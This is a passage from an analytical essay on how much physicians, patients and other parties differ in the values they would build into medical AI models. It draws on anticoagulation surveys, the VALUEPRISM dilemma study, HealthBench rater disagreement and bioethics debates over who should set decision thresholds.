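These are averages, and individuals within each group differed widely. In Nova Scotia, the standard deviation for acceptable bleeds on warfarin was 6.1 among physicians and 7.1 among patients. If each group's answers followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen physician would accept more bleeding than a randomly chosen patient about 22% of the time, despite the large difference in averages. Alonso-Coello, Montori, Devereaux and colleagues (2008) described the plan for a similar study in Spain in *Values and preferences in oral anticoagulation in patients with atrial fibrillation*. They later interviewed 96 patients and 96 physicians and also found wide variation within each group.

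*Patients' Preferences Matter* (Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn, 2012), a report for the British health think tank the King's Fund, cites a 2005 study in which many elderly patients with atrial fibrillation were far more wary of blood thinners than doctors imagined, because they feared a bleed that would be hard to stop. This points in the opposite direction from the finding of Devereaux and colleagues but does not directly contradict it, because they asked physicians what they themselves would accept, whereas the 2005 study concerns what doctors think their patients feel.

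### What doctors believe patients want

An editor who tries to apply patients' values can still get them wrong. In *Stop the silent misdiagnosis* (2012), Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn report that doctors believed 71% of breast cancer patients rated keeping their breast as a top priority, while only 7% did. Doctors also believed that 96% of those considering chemotherapy gave top priority to living as long as possible, while 59% did.

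Mulley and colleagues took these numbers from *Development of instruments to measure the quality of breast cancer treatment decisions* (Lee, Dominik and colleagues, 2010), which Mulley co-wrote. As its title indicates, that paper was meant to develop questionnaires, not to estimate how common each goal is among women with breast cancer.

A later survey by several of the same researchers makes the 7% hard to generalise. *Measuring decision quality* (Sepucha, Belkora and colleagues, 2012) reports replies from 440 women treated for early breast cancer at four academic cancer centres. At least 30% of them put keeping the breast among their three most important goals. On a scale from 0 to 10, women who had had only the lump removed gave keeping the breast an average rating of 6.6, compared with 3.0 among women who had had a mastectomy.

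It is not clear whether the women's goals shaped their choice of operation or the operation shaped their goals. The women answered about two and a half years after the decision, and Sepucha and colleagues accept that their goals had probably changed by then. A woman who has lost a breast has good reason to decide that keeping it was not so important. The same problem affects a more reassuring result from the survey, that 89% of the women had the operation their goals predicted. The researchers also fitted the predictions to the operations these women received, so a close match was likely.

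In at least one set of respondents, doctors greatly overestimated how many breast cancer patients cared most about keeping the breast, but 7% is not a reliable estimate of the true share. The size of the gap probably depends on which patients answer, when they answer and how the question is worded.

What patients want also depends on what they know. Mulley and colleagues describe a study of back pain in which full information cut the share of patients with a herniated disc who chose surgery from 47% to 32%. Among patients with spinal stenosis, a narrowing of the spinal canal, the share rose from 29% to 39%. Both changes made sense, because herniated discs usually get better without surgery and stenosis does not. A doctor who relied on the patients' first answers would have overestimated how many in the first group would want surgery once informed, and underestimated how many in the second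 would.

Doctors' own values are also hard to identify. Mulley and colleagues cite a 2011 study that found major differences between what doctors advise for patients and what they choose as patients themselves. An editor might set a threshold by either standard, and readers could not tell from the number which one was used.

### Fifty dilemmas

Experts can also be compared with one another. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 cases in which a physician must choose between two medically reasonable options. They call the cases and their method of analysing the choices VALUEPRISM. One case is a psychiatric emergency in which the physician must either hold a patient against their will or let them go.

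In each case, at least two of four values from medical ethics conflict: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (acting in the patient's interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (treating people fairly and balancing individual and public goods). The involuntary hold promotes beneficence and nonmaleficence but violates autonomy and justice.

Twenty-five American physicians answered all 50 cases without seeing one another's answers. In 24 cases neither option won more than 70% of the votes. The median case split the panel 18 to 7, going by the entropy that Chandak and colleagues report. (Entropy is a measure of how divided a set of choices is. For two options it runs from 0, when every choice is the same, to 1, when they divide evenly.)

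Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement among several people, was 0.244. It compares the agreement that researchers observe with the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. With two equally popular options, two people choosing at random agree half the time, so a kappa of 0.244 means two physicians from this panel agreed on about 62% of cases.

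Much of this disagreement results from how the cases were designed. A language model, GPT-5.2, drafted them under instructions to keep the options balanced and to avoid questions that clinical guidelines settle. Physicians then rejected 60 of the 110 drafts they reviewed, often because the answer depended on medical evidence rather than values. The result shows that one physician's choice is a poor guide to another's when the medical facts are fixed, the patient's wishes are known and the decision depends on values, but it doesn't measure how often physicians disagree in ordinary practice. The panel was a convenience sample, mostly from academic medical centres, and a broader group might be more or less divided.

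### From choices to a value profile

Chandak and colleagues also estimate a value profile for each physician, meaning the relative weight the person gives to competing values, as inferred from their choices. They start by labelling each option. An option scores +1 on a value it promotes, −1 on a value it violates and 0 if it does neither. Subtracting the second option's score from the first option's gives a difference, Δ, for each of the four values. The method then assumes that

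log-odds of choosing the first option = wA·ΔA + wB·ΔB + wN·ΔN + wJ·ΔJ

and finds the weights w that best fit the person's 50 choices. This has the same form as the pneumonia model, except that the inputs are gains and losses in autonomy, beneficence, nonmaleficence and justice.

Suppose a physician's weights are 0.5 for autonomy and 0.2 for each of the others. In one case the first option promotes nonmaleficence and violates autonomy, and the second does the reverse. The differences are +2 for nonmaleficence and −2 for autonomy, so the log-odds are 0.4 − 1.0 = −0.6, and the physician has a 35% chance of choosing the first option.

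The last step turns the weights into shares that add up to 100%. Each share is proportional to e^(w/T). The researchers set T to 0.262 after testing the method on simulated decision-makers whose priorities they knew. This physician's profile would be 51% autonomy and about 16% for each of the other values. The profile looks more lopsided than the physician's behaviour, since they would still choose against autonomy in about a third of cases like this one.

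When the researchers pooled the votes of all 25 physicians, autonomy received 43.7%. Individual profiles are much less certain because each rests on only 50 choices. For 14 of the 25, a statistical test could not rule out that they weighted all four values equally.

The labels are the weakest part of the method. Eight physicians labelled the cases again without seeing the original labels, and any two of them agreed only 59% of the time, even though all eight had helped to write or approve the cases. In 83% of the disagreements, one physician thought an option had no bearing on a value and another thought it did. The new labels changed the top-ranked value for 6 of the 12 language models tested, and only 2 models kept the same order for all four values. The ranking of models by their distance from the physicians was more stable.

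A profile that puts autonomy first may therefore reflect whoever labelled the cases as much as the person who made the choices. This problem does not affect the split votes, which do not depend on the labels.

### Twelve models and the same dilemmas

Each of the 12 models answered every case ten times, at a setting that allowed its answers to vary. For 11 of them the median entropy was zero, so the model gave the same recommendation all ten times in at least half the cases. The models were no less consistent on the cases that divided the physicians. The correlation between a model's variability and the physicians' disagreement ranged from −0.18 to 0.29, with an average very close to zero.

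Comparing one model's ten answers with the answers of 25 different people doesn't show that models are unusually rigid. One physician who answered the same case ten times might also be consistent, but nobody tested this. The comparison is still realistic for patients. Twenty-five physicians in a hospital bring 25 sets of priorities, and a patient can ask for a second opinion. If all the physicians rely on one model, every patient's case is judged by the same priorities.

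The models differed from one another about as much as the physicians did. Eight had profiles within the individual physicians' range. The other four (GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Sonar Pro) gave autonomy only 6% to 13%. Chandak and colleagues caution that the profiles apply only to the versions they tested.

A reader might miss a model's priorities when reading its answers, because the explanations usually covered values on both sides of a case before recommending one option, even when the model chose that option every time.

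### Agreement on what makes a good answer

Experts also disagree when they judge a model's work, and developers increasingly use their judgements to train models. HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark for medical conversations, includes tens of thousands of judgements by physicians on whether an answer meets a particular criterion, such as asking for missing information. OpenAI reported that physicians agreed with one another 55% to 75% of the time.

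Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians and found a split in 22.5% of cases. The physicians agreed in the other 77.5%, but they marked the criterion as met 77% of the time, and two people who said "met" at random at that rate would agree on about 65% of cases. Corrected for chance as in Fleiss' kappa, the physicians' agreement is a little under 0.4.

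Borgohain and Mariathas then asked where the variation in the judgements came from. The physician's identity accounted for only 2.4% of it, the criterion accounted for 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% was specific to the case.

The 2.4% measures only whether some physicians are stricter than others across the board, so it doesn't show that physicians have much the same values. Two physicians can pass the same number of answers and still disagree whenever a patient's wishes conflict with the safest treatment. Those disagreements would be counted in the 81.8%, along with any inconsistency in a physician's own judgments. The two cannot be separated because no physician judged the same case twice. Inconsistency may account for a large part of the 81.8%. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who looked again at breast biopsies with borderline abnormal cells repeated their own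 diagnosis only 53% of the time.

Some disagreements have nothing to do with values. Physicians split on 28.0% of cases in which the conversation left out information or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.2% of cases without such gaps. When the information was complete but the medicine was uncertain, they split on 13.4%, about the same as in cases without gaps. Two physicians with the same values can reach opposite verdicts if they fill a gap with different assumptions about the patient. A hospital whose experts disagree about an edit should first check that they have the same patients in mind. This will not settle most disputes, because missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

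### Two specialties, two kinds of edit

In a smaller study, experts in different fields edited rubrics for patient cases. *CLR-voyance* (Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for training models to reason about hospital patients. A language model that can see what later happened to the patient writes the rubric for each case, while the model in training cannot see the outcome. Two orthopaedic surgeons reviewed rubrics for spine cases, and two family physicians reviewed rubrics for obesity cases.

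| | Spine | Obesity |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria judged relevant | 83.1% | 94.0% |
| Criteria reworded | 3.4% | 0% |
| Criteria added | 2.7% | 0% |

Nagar and colleagues say the surgeons edited "aggressively", which seems strong for a rewording rate of 3.4%, though the surgeons also rejected about one criterion in six. The physicians' reasons are more revealing than the rates. The surgeons wanted answers to cover everything, and one comment was that "missing something is medical negligence". The family physicians wanted the answer first and fewer tests, and thought exhaustive investigations were unwise when resources were limited.

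The physicians disagreed about which error is worse, and this also affected which model they preferred. In a blind comparison with GPT-5, the surgeons preferred the CLR-voyance model 85.6% of the time and the family physicians 48.0%. Its answers were nearly three times as long as GPT-5's across the system's test cases.

The study had only two physicians in each group, so it cannot show that spine surgeons in general are more afraid of omissions. The contrast could come from the four individuals, from where they worked or from the cases, since a missed spinal injury can do damage within hours and obesity rarely does. The two groups also did not review the same rubrics. But the researchers used the physicians' annotations to adapt the prompts used to write and grade later rubrics, so four people's preferences could influence what a model learns.

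### What one editor brings

The Nova Scotia figures give a sense of how much the choice of editor matters. The model that suggests warfarin above a 5% risk of stroke suits the average physician, who would accept 10.3 extra bleeds. A physician one standard deviation more cautious about bleeding would accept 4.2, which puts the threshold at about 12%. One who is one standard deviation less cautious would accept 16.4, which puts it at about 3%. All three would count as ordinary members of the profession. Replacing one with another can move the threshold by nine percentage points, whereas replacing the average physician with the average patient moves it by two.

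Some of that spread is probably noise, since a person might answer differently a week later. But a threshold set in a passing mood stays in place until someone changes it.

Asking more physicians reduces the spread. The average of nine randomly chosen physicians would usually fall between 8.3 and 12.3 bleeds, which would put the line between about 4% and 6%. But enlarging the panel only brings the result closer to the physicians' average, and would never bring the line to the 3% that suits the average patient. This limit applies even if experts ought to make such decisions, because a panel of physicians cannot learn from its own votes that patients would vote differently.

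A standard correction for the difference between doctors' and patients' values would not work, because the two do not always differ in the same direction. The anticoagulation studies in Canada and Japan suggest that patients want more preventive treatment than physicians would choose. But in a dementia study that Mulley and colleagues cite, patients valued staying alive with severe cognitive decline less than doctors believed. If an editor generalized from the anticoagulation studies and adjusted a model to favor more treatment at the end of life, the model would move further from what the patients in the dementia study wanted.

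## Who has a claim to have their values encoded?

Yu and colleagues describe a 14-year-old boy whose growth hormone level peaked at 8 after stimulation. That is below the American cutoff of 10 for a normal result, but above the cutoff of 7 used in many other countries. His height is at the tenth percentile for his age, and his bones are developing on time. They contrast him with an 8-year-old boy who is below the third percentile, whose hormone level peaks below 2, and who has a mutation in the gene for the hormone. Treating the younger boy is uncontroversial. For the older boy, experts disagree about the diagnostic cutoff, but at least as much of the controversy comes from how he, his parents, the doctor, the insurer and the drug maker weigh the risks and benefits of treatment.

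Any of the five could tell a language model to take their side. Giving it no instruction is also a choice of values, because GPT-4's default recommendation reflects its training data and the people whose ratings shaped it. For InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, about 40 contractors provided those ratings. Yu and colleagues ask whose values should go into medical models and leave the question unresolved, but a hospital that writes standing instructions for a model has to answer it.

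### The affected person

Patients live with the result of a medical decision, and they differ in what they want from it. In a 2022 commentary in *Nature Medicine*, Jonathan Birch, Kathleen Creel and two colleagues argue that software should therefore not apply one fixed threshold to everybody. Their main example is breast cancer screening. A model reads a mammogram and estimates the probability of cancer, and the software may turn this estimate into advice, such as recommending a recall whenever the probability is above 70%.

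A 70% threshold makes sense, by the threshold formula, only for someone who thinks a needless recall is more than twice as bad as a missed cancer. Stanford HAI's *Dialing in Patient Attitudes* (2022), a news article about the commentary, suggests 90% for a patient who is averse to treatment, which would make a needless recall nine times as bad. Both numbers are only illustrations, but they look reasonable until one works out these ratios, which patients seldom get the chance to do.

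Birch and colleagues compare six ways of organising the decision.

| Pathway | What the model provides | What the clinician does |
|---|---|---|
| A | A probability | Reads the image and fits the recommendation to the patient's values |
| B | A recommendation fitted to the patient's values | Reads the image, then accepts or overturns the recommendation |
| C | A probability | Reads the image and recommends without knowing the patient's values |
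| D | A recommendation from a fixed threshold | Reads the image, then accepts or overturns the recommendation |
| E | A recommendation from a fixed threshold | Nothing |
| F | A recommendation fitted to the patient's values | Nothing |

They favour A and B. Pathway C keeps a human in charge and does not hide probabilities from the clinician, but they reject it because the patient's values play no part. They reject F, which does consider the patient's values, because patients do not currently want decisions made without a human reader. A Dutch study found little public support for letting AI read mammograms alone, and most of the American patient-advocacy groups that Birch and colleagues surveyed accepted AI only alongside a human reader.

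Pathways A and B need a profile of each patient's attitudes to risk. Birch and colleagues would get this from a questionnaire like those financial advisers use, but they admit several difficulties. The wording of a question can sway the answer. Someone who usually accepts risk may want to be careful this time, so patients must be able to override their own profile. Many patients have never heard of overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. Clinicians may lack the training or the will to use the profiles, and a model trained on little data may produce a probability that looks more precise than it is. Some patients will have no preference or will decline to give one, so the software still needs a default threshold, which someone other than the patient must choose.

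An earlier edit to the model can also undermine a patient's choice of threshold. If a patient chooses a 5% threshold, but an editor has already raised similar patients' scores out of caution, the patient will be recalled at a true risk below 5%. Letting patients choose thresholds respects their values only if no one has already adjusted the probabilities to reflect someone else's values.

McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, makes a similar argument about treatment. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which learned from cancer specialists at a New York hospital, ranked treatments by how well they prolonged life, but some terminally ill patients would rather have comfort than more time. McDougall objects that the ranking was not based on the patient's own values and that nothing prompted doctors or patients to notice that it involved value judgments. McDougall calls for "value-flexible" systems,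 in which the patient's goals determine the ranking. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* describes the danger as a return of paternalism, with the programmer's values replacing the patient's.

The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci replied that McDougall had not separated giving advice from making a decision, since a doctor and patient can read a ranked list and choose the last item. McDougall had anticipated something like this and answered that the patient's values then enter only as a reaction to someone else's ranking. This seems right about influence, because a patient who wants comfort care and finds it marked in red has to argue against the software's ranking. Debrabander and Mertes (2021) later revisited the exchange in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*.

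Matching a model's goal to the patient's goal does not solve the problem either. *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* imagines Alice, who would accept harsh chemotherapy if it let her live to see her granddaughter's birth. An algorithm that ranks treatments by life expectancy seems to suit her, but her doctor cannot tell from the ranking whether chemotherapy would give her enough extra weeks to be worth the discomfort. *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?* concludes from such problems that patients should help interpret a model's output, not just supply preferences for others to feed into it.

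The main objection to the affected person's claim is that many decisions affect other people too. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) distinguishes between direct alignment, where a system serves its operator's goals, and social alignment, where it also accounts for effects on everyone else. Suppose a hospital has 40 monitored beds and a 5% threshold fills them. If patients chose their own thresholds and most chose 2%, perhaps 90 would qualify. The hospital would have to rank them, and it could hardly put an anxious patient ahead of a sicker one who worries less. In lending, most applicants would choose whatever threshold got them the loan. In child welfare, the child's and parents' interests may conflict, and the child may be too young to express a preference.

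These cases limit the claim but don't defeat it. Patients can still refuse a bed even when they can't demand one. As a group, they also have a claim to help decide how the hospital ranks them for beds, since they are the ones who will go without.

### The professional

A physician who acts on a model's advice is accountable for the result. *Owning Decisions* explains why this gives the physician a stake in the model's values. If a decision aid gets the facts right but weighs them differently than the physician would, a physician who follows its advice acts on a value judgement they may not share and may not have noticed. *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?* likewise holds that clinicians vouch for the trade-offs in the tools they use. It would be unfair to make them vouch for trade-offs they have no say in.

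Expertise brings duties as well. Douglas compares an expert who makes a public claim to a person who shouts "Fire!" in a building. People may get hurt rushing out after a false alarm, or burn if the warning comes too late, so anyone who might shout must consider both mistakes. A physician who knows how a model tends to fail has the same responsibility and can't escape it by saying that other people should deal with values.

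Accountability gives physicians a good claim to understand a model's values and to refuse to act on them. It less clearly entitles them to encode their own. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) suggest a different basis for the professional's claim. They argue that an AI system should follow the standards that suit its social role, because anyone's preferences can change, conflict or be unjust. They point out that much existing training already works this way, though developers describe it as learning human preferences. The people who rate a model's answers usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether they would enjoy it. On this view, a surgeon who edits a rubric should ask what a good medical adviser would say, which may differ from what the surgeon would want as a patient.

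Zhi-Xuan and colleagues sketch standards for a general-purpose assistant. It should not assume that it knows what a person wants. It should recognise that some options are hard to compare, help the person make an informed choice without choosing for them, and refuse to harm others. An adviser that met these standards would tell the boy what two years of injections involve and how little height he might gain, and would not pretend that medicine can determine whether the gain is worth it. The standards therefore leave much of the decision to the patient. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate its standards, so the profession would not set them alone.

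Some philosophers would give the profession more authority. The bioethicist John Arras writes that Edmund Pellegrino and Leon Kass think physicians can find all the moral guidance they need in the nature and goals of medicine itself. If the goal is healing, a doctor might decline to give hormones to a healthy boy who is short. But while that goal can give doctors a reason to refuse to take part, it doesn't determine how much risk a patient who does need healing should accept.

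The best-known objection to professional authority comes from another bioethicist, Robert Veatch. In his 1973 essay *Generalization of Expertise*, he argued that people wrongly extend an expert's authority from technical matters to value judgements in the same field. The physicians' split over dilemmas with the medical facts held fixed is evidence for this, since they could not have learned which side was right by learning more medicine.

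Veatch later applied the argument to a committee that assessed the safety of the anthrax vaccine, as *Moral expertise in the clinic* (McClimans and Slowther, 2016) discusses. The committee had too little data to draw conclusions about long-term side effects, but it noted that the short-term ones resembled those of other vaccines and judged that the uncertainty did not outweigh the benefits. How much uncertainty is acceptable depends partly on how important the vaccinated people's work is, such as fighting a particular war or delivering the post, and vaccine researchers have no special knowledge of that. Crosby gives a more general reason in *There Is No Moral Authority in Medicine*, which is that doctors are professionally competent in only one part of the human good. The boy's height matters to him because of his friends, his confidence and perhaps his sport, and a hormone specialist is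 not an expert on these.

McClimans and Slowther review several positions in the debate about moral expertise, which concerns whether anyone can be an authority on such questions. Bernward Gesang thinks moral philosophers are experts only in a weak sense, because they can't silence a non-expert as a full expert can. An ethicist can't tell the other members of a hospital's ethics committee "You're wrong" the way a physicist can tell a student. Christopher Cowley denies that there is any expertise in morality, because the same facts can matter differently to different people. Jukka Varelius replies that values also affect scientists' choice of hypotheses and their analysis of data, so if values rule out expertise in ethics, they rule it out in science too.

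McClimans and Slowther develop Varelius's reply into a defence of experts in general. Good doctors reach different conclusions about the same patient, partly because their experience and values differ, which is why second opinions are useful. Experts therefore do not have to agree with one another, but they do have to make a recommendation and be open about the values behind it.

This convincingly answers the argument that disagreement over values makes expertise impossible. It doesn't answer Veatch's objection, because an expert who must disclose values so that others can weigh them is an adviser, not an authority. The defence also applies poorly to edits. A patient who hears a recommendation and the reasons for it can reject both, but a patient whose score an editor has raised receives only a number. The edit leaves the non-expert no opportunity to disagree, which Gesang thinks only a full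 expert may do.

A more modest reply to Veatch is that doctors may know a lot about what is good for a patient even if they have no special authority over it. An oncologist who has watched hundreds of people live with a drug's side effects may correctly predict what a new patient will regret. This kind of knowledge deserves a place in an edit. But it is knowledge of patients' values, so other people can check it against what patients say, and doctors' guesses can be badly wrong.

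### The hospital and the insurer

An insurer has an obvious financial motive for refusing to pay for growth hormone, but it also has a better reason. Its money comes from all its members, so whatever it spends on two centimetres of height for one boy is not available for another member's cancer treatment. Scholars of health care rationing broadly agree that a legitimate body may limit what it pays for even when reasonable people disagree about where the limits should be. Hospitals can make the same argument about beds and staff. If nurses can respond to only 30 alerts a day, a threshold that produces 200 will not protect patients, because most of the alerts will go unanswered.

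A self-interested organisation will make this argument too. An insurer can call a refusal stewardship when the savings go to its shareholders, and a hospital that fears lawsuits can lower a threshold and call it caution, while its patients undergo the extra tests. Three questions help distinguish stewardship from self-interest. Would the organisation tell its members or patients what weight it uses? Does it apply the same weight to everyone in the same position? Does the money or capacity it saves go to other people's care? An insurer that can answer yes to all three has a reasonable claim to set limits on spending. The drug maker has no shared fund to look after. It can supply evidence about what the hormone does, but its interest in selling more gives it no claim to decide how much a centimetre is worth.

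Even legitimate limits on spending belong only in some models. If an insurer's own model applies a limit on coverage, the family knows who refused and can appeal. If the doctor's model applies the same limit, the family hears that the treatment isn't medically advisable. They may never learn that cost played a part, and so not think to pay for the treatment themselves or contest the decision.

The deployer's values will probably prevail, whether or not they should, because the deployer controls the settings. McClimans and Slowther report a dispute about this between advocates and critics of "values-based practice", an approach that tries to balance everyone's values in medical decisions. Bob Brecher objected that, behind the talk of respect and balance, the values of "whoever holds effective power" would prevail. Kenneth Fulford, who developed the approach, answered that this would be a misuse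 of the approach and that training staff to recognise and discuss values offers some protection. Such training would help only doctors who have noticed the insurer's limit.

### The auditor

An auditor's authority to tell a bank to remove an input from its lending model comes from a law, a regulation or a contract, not from any strong feelings the auditor may have about fairness. If the rule bans an input, the auditor has a strong claim to have it removed, because lawmakers have already made the value judgement and voters can hold them responsible for it.

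However, rules often leave room for discretion. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) discusses a survey of 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI. The guidelines converged on five principles, including justice and fairness, but differed on what those principles meant. Some people think fairness concerns only the process, such as whether a system is biased, while others think it also concerns who ends up better or worse off. An auditor enforcing a rule that requires fairness must choose between these readings, which can require opposite edits to the same curve.

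American agencies met this problem when they began to rely on scientists to assess risks. McClimans and Slowther, drawing on Douglas, describe how the National Research Council recommended guidelines to limit the scientists' discretion. Under one such guideline, scientists might have to assume that a chemical that causes cancer in rodents also causes it in humans. If they applied this rigidly, they would ignore good evidence that a particular chemical harms only rats. If they may make exceptions, they have to judge how much evidence justifies one, and that judgement again depends on their values. Douglas adds that a fully rigid procedure would only shift the judgement to whoever designed it.

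Leaving the judgement to the people who write the rules, rather than to auditors, may be an advantage, since rule-writers are usually more accountable than those who check compliance. Where a rule leaves a choice, an auditor has no better claim than any other expert to have their values encoded. Auditors can't refer every ambiguity back to the legislature, but they can say which reading they adopted and why, and give the bank or its customers a chance to contest it.

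A clear rule can also be a bad one. Doctors estimate how well a patient's kidneys work from an equation that uses creatinine, age and sex. Yu and colleagues explain that until 2021, guidelines also recommended adjusting for whether the patient was Black, which had made the estimates more accurate in the original studies. The adjustment gave Black patients a higher estimate of kidney function for the same creatinine level, which could delay their eligibility for a transplant. An auditor who compared hospitals with the guidelines would have had to mark the adjustment as correct. Major hospitals began to challenge it in 2020, and a national task force later recommended a new equation without race, to balance accuracy and equity. The auditor's mandate was enough to establish what the guidelines required at the time, but deciding whether hospitals should follow them took a wider argument.

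### The public

Gabriel starts from the premise that people disagree about morality for good reasons and will continue to do so. Even if someone found the true moral theory, they could not reliably convince everyone else, and building it into powerful AI would impose it on those who remained unconvinced. Gabriel therefore asks how people who disagree could choose principles fairly, and considers three approaches.

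One approach is to look for principles that people already share, though perhaps for different reasons. The philosopher John Rawls called this an overlapping consensus, and Gabriel thinks human rights are the most promising example. A ban on violence has wide support, but experts can't use it to decide where to set a threshold. A right to health care offers more guidance, but fewer people agree on what it includes.

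Another approach is Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own place in society or their own moral beliefs. Gabriel expects people behind the veil to want AI that is safe and under some human control, and to oppose large gaps between those who gain from it and those who lose. Gabriel does not discuss medical thresholds, but the experiment works well for them. Someone behind the veil does not know whether they will fear cancer or surgery more, so they would have little reason to accept a single recall threshold for everyone if letting each patient choose left no one else worse off. When beds are scarce, one patient's choice does leave others worse off, so people behind the veil would need a common rule and might well give priority to the sickest.

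The third approach combines people's views by adding up their preferences or by voting. It faces a mathematical obstacle, which the growth-hormone case can illustrate. Suppose three of the parties rank the options like this:

- The boy: treat now, wait a year, never treat
- The doctor: wait a year, never treat, treat now
- The insurer: never treat, treat now, wait a year

Treating now beats waiting, waiting beats never treating, and never treating beats treating now, each by two votes to one. Whichever option wins, a majority prefers another. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved more generally that no rule for combining individual rankings can always meet a few conditions that seem mild and reasonable. Gabriel accepts this but notes that voting still treats people as equals and can make a decision legitimate because people have actually endorsed it. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021)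 adds that principles are legitimate only if those who set them first recognise other people's right to speak about them.

The more serious worry for a patient is that a majority can outvote them. Suppose 60 of 100 women prefer a 5% recall threshold and 40 prefer 2%. A vote gives all of them 5%, so 40 women get a threshold they didn't want, even though the other 60 would have lost nothing if each woman had chosen for herself. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that majorities can also do active harm. If most of the people who label training data do not notice insults aimed at a minority, a model trained on their average judgement will fail to detect those insults too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the people a decision affects most, who often understand the harm better, or in some cases giving them a veto.

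These remedies suit harms to a minority, but they do not work for allocating scarce beds, because every patient waiting for one is seriously affected and giving each of them a veto would leave the beds empty. The public has to choose a rule for allocating the beds that some patients will dislike. It has a stronger claim to choose than the doctors or the insurer, as long as the patients who lose out had a say in the rule and can see that the hospital applies it to everyone.

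### Matching claims to decisions

No single party has the strongest claim to have its values encoded in every edit. Much of the disagreement about whose values should count is easier to handle after identifying what kind of decision an edit involves.

| Type of decision | Example | Strongest claim | What remains in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual correction | Removing the sepsis model's false peak at 96°F | The professional | What to do when the evidence runs out |
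| Individual trade-off | A recall threshold for mammograms | The affected person | The default for people who state no preference, and who speaks for a child |
| Allocation | Choosing who gets a monitored bed | The public, usually through an accountable body | How much priority the worst off should get, and when a payer may act for the public |
| Legal requirement | Removing an input that the law forbids | The auditor, on the lawmaker's behalf | What vague terms such as "fair" require |

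The professional's claim to make factual corrections is the most secure of the four, because others can test the corrections. It is also the easiest to extend to value judgments. When there isn't enough evidence to settle the facts, as with the centenarians, the editor has to judge which error is worse, but the patient should decide that when the trade-off is an individual one.

A shared equation can inform more than one type of decision. Doctors use the equation's estimate of kidney function to choose a patient's drug dose, where accuracy for that patient matters most. They also use it to decide who is eligible for a transplant, where a change that helps one patient can move another down the list. A professional body may be well placed to revise the equation for dosing, but for transplants it also needs to hear from the public and from people with kidney disease.

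The 14-year-old's case contains all four types. Specialists should answer the factual question of whether a peak of 8 predicts a good response to the hormone. The boy should have the main say in whether two centimetres would be worth two years of injections, although his parents may disagree and it is not obvious how much their view should count at his age. The insurer should decide whether other members pay, if it can defend its limit to them. The law determines who must consent. If the hospital combines the answers in a single standing instruction, the model will give the family one recommendation, and they will not be able to tell whether to dispute it with the boy's doctor or his insurer.

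## How can value inputs be gathered legitimately?

A hospital that leaves the decision about growth hormone to the boy still has to find out what he wants. One that sets a single alarm threshold for a whole ward has to find out what hundreds of people want. Information about what people care about is a value input when someone uses it to set a model's behaviour. When people's answers conflict, the hospital also has to combine them, and it needs some authority to impose the result on those who disagree with it.

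### Putting a number on a preference

Medical decision analysts have measured preferences for decades, and Yu and colleagues think developers of medical AI can learn from them. The simplest method is a rating scale, on which a person places a state of health between death and perfect health. It is quick, but it leaves out risk, which most medical decisions involve.

The standard gamble includes risk. Suppose an interviewer asks a patient about a stroke that would leave one arm weak. The patient can live ten years with the weak arm for certain, or take a gamble that brings ten healthy years with probability p and immediate death with probability 1 − p. The interviewer varies p until the patient has no preference between the two. Healthy life counts as 1 and death as 0, so if that happens at p = 0.80, the gamble is worth 0.80 × 1 + 0.20 × 0, and the weak arm has a utility of 0.80.

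An analyst can turn this number into a threshold. Suppose a daily drug would always prevent the stroke, and the same patient's answers give life on the drug, with its side effects, a value of 0.99. Taking the drug means a certain loss of 0.01. Going without it means a loss of 0.20 if the stroke happens, or r × 0.20 on average, where r is the risk of a stroke. The drug is worth taking when r × 0.20 ≥ 0.01, so the threshold is a stroke risk of 0.01/0.20, or 5%.

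Small changes in the patient's answers can change this threshold a lot. If the patient rated life on the drug at 0.98 instead of 0.99, the threshold would double to 10%. To choose between those ratings, the patient has to know whether they would accept a 1% or a 2% risk of death to be free of the side effects, and few people can say that with confidence.

The time trade-off replaces the risk of death with a shorter life. The interviewer asks how many healthy years would be as good as ten years with the weak arm. An answer of seven gives a utility of 7/10, or 0.70. The stroke now lowers utility by 0.30, and if the drug still lowers it by 0.01, the threshold falls to 3.3%. The time trade-off often gives a lower utility than the standard gamble, because people who dislike gambling with their lives refuse the gamble unless the odds are very good, which raises the utility it gives for the weak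 arm.

In a discrete choice experiment, the method of the Japanese study of blood thinners, researchers vary the risks in pairs of imaginary treatments, and each person picks one from every pair. A statistical model then infers the weights, as it did for the physicians' value profiles. If a percentage point of stroke risk has a weight of −0.6 and a point of bleeding risk has a weight of −0.2, people are treating a stroke as three times as bad as a bleed. A drug that causes six extra bleeds per 100 patients would then have to prevent at least two strokes. Choosing is easier than naming a probability, but researchers usually pool many people's choices to estimate the weights, so the result describes a group. Yu and colleagues point out that an individual's utilities may differ from it.

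All of these methods are sensitive to wording. Yu and colleagues cite a 1982 experiment by Barbara McNeil, Stephen Pauker and others, in which patients, students and physicians imagined having lung cancer and chose between surgery and radiation. They found surgery more attractive when the researchers gave the chance of living rather than the chance of dying, although the information was the same. A hospital could therefore shift its patients' threshold by rewording the questionnaire, without telling them anything false. One safeguard is to give each wording to half of the patients and publish both results. If the two wordings give 5% and 9%, the hospital cannot use the survey to decide where to set the threshold within that range.

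Decision curve analysis, which Yu and colleagues describe as an alternative to measuring utilities directly, shows how useful a model is across a range of thresholds. If an edit improves the model at every threshold that patients might want, the hospital can accept the edit without patients having to agree on one.

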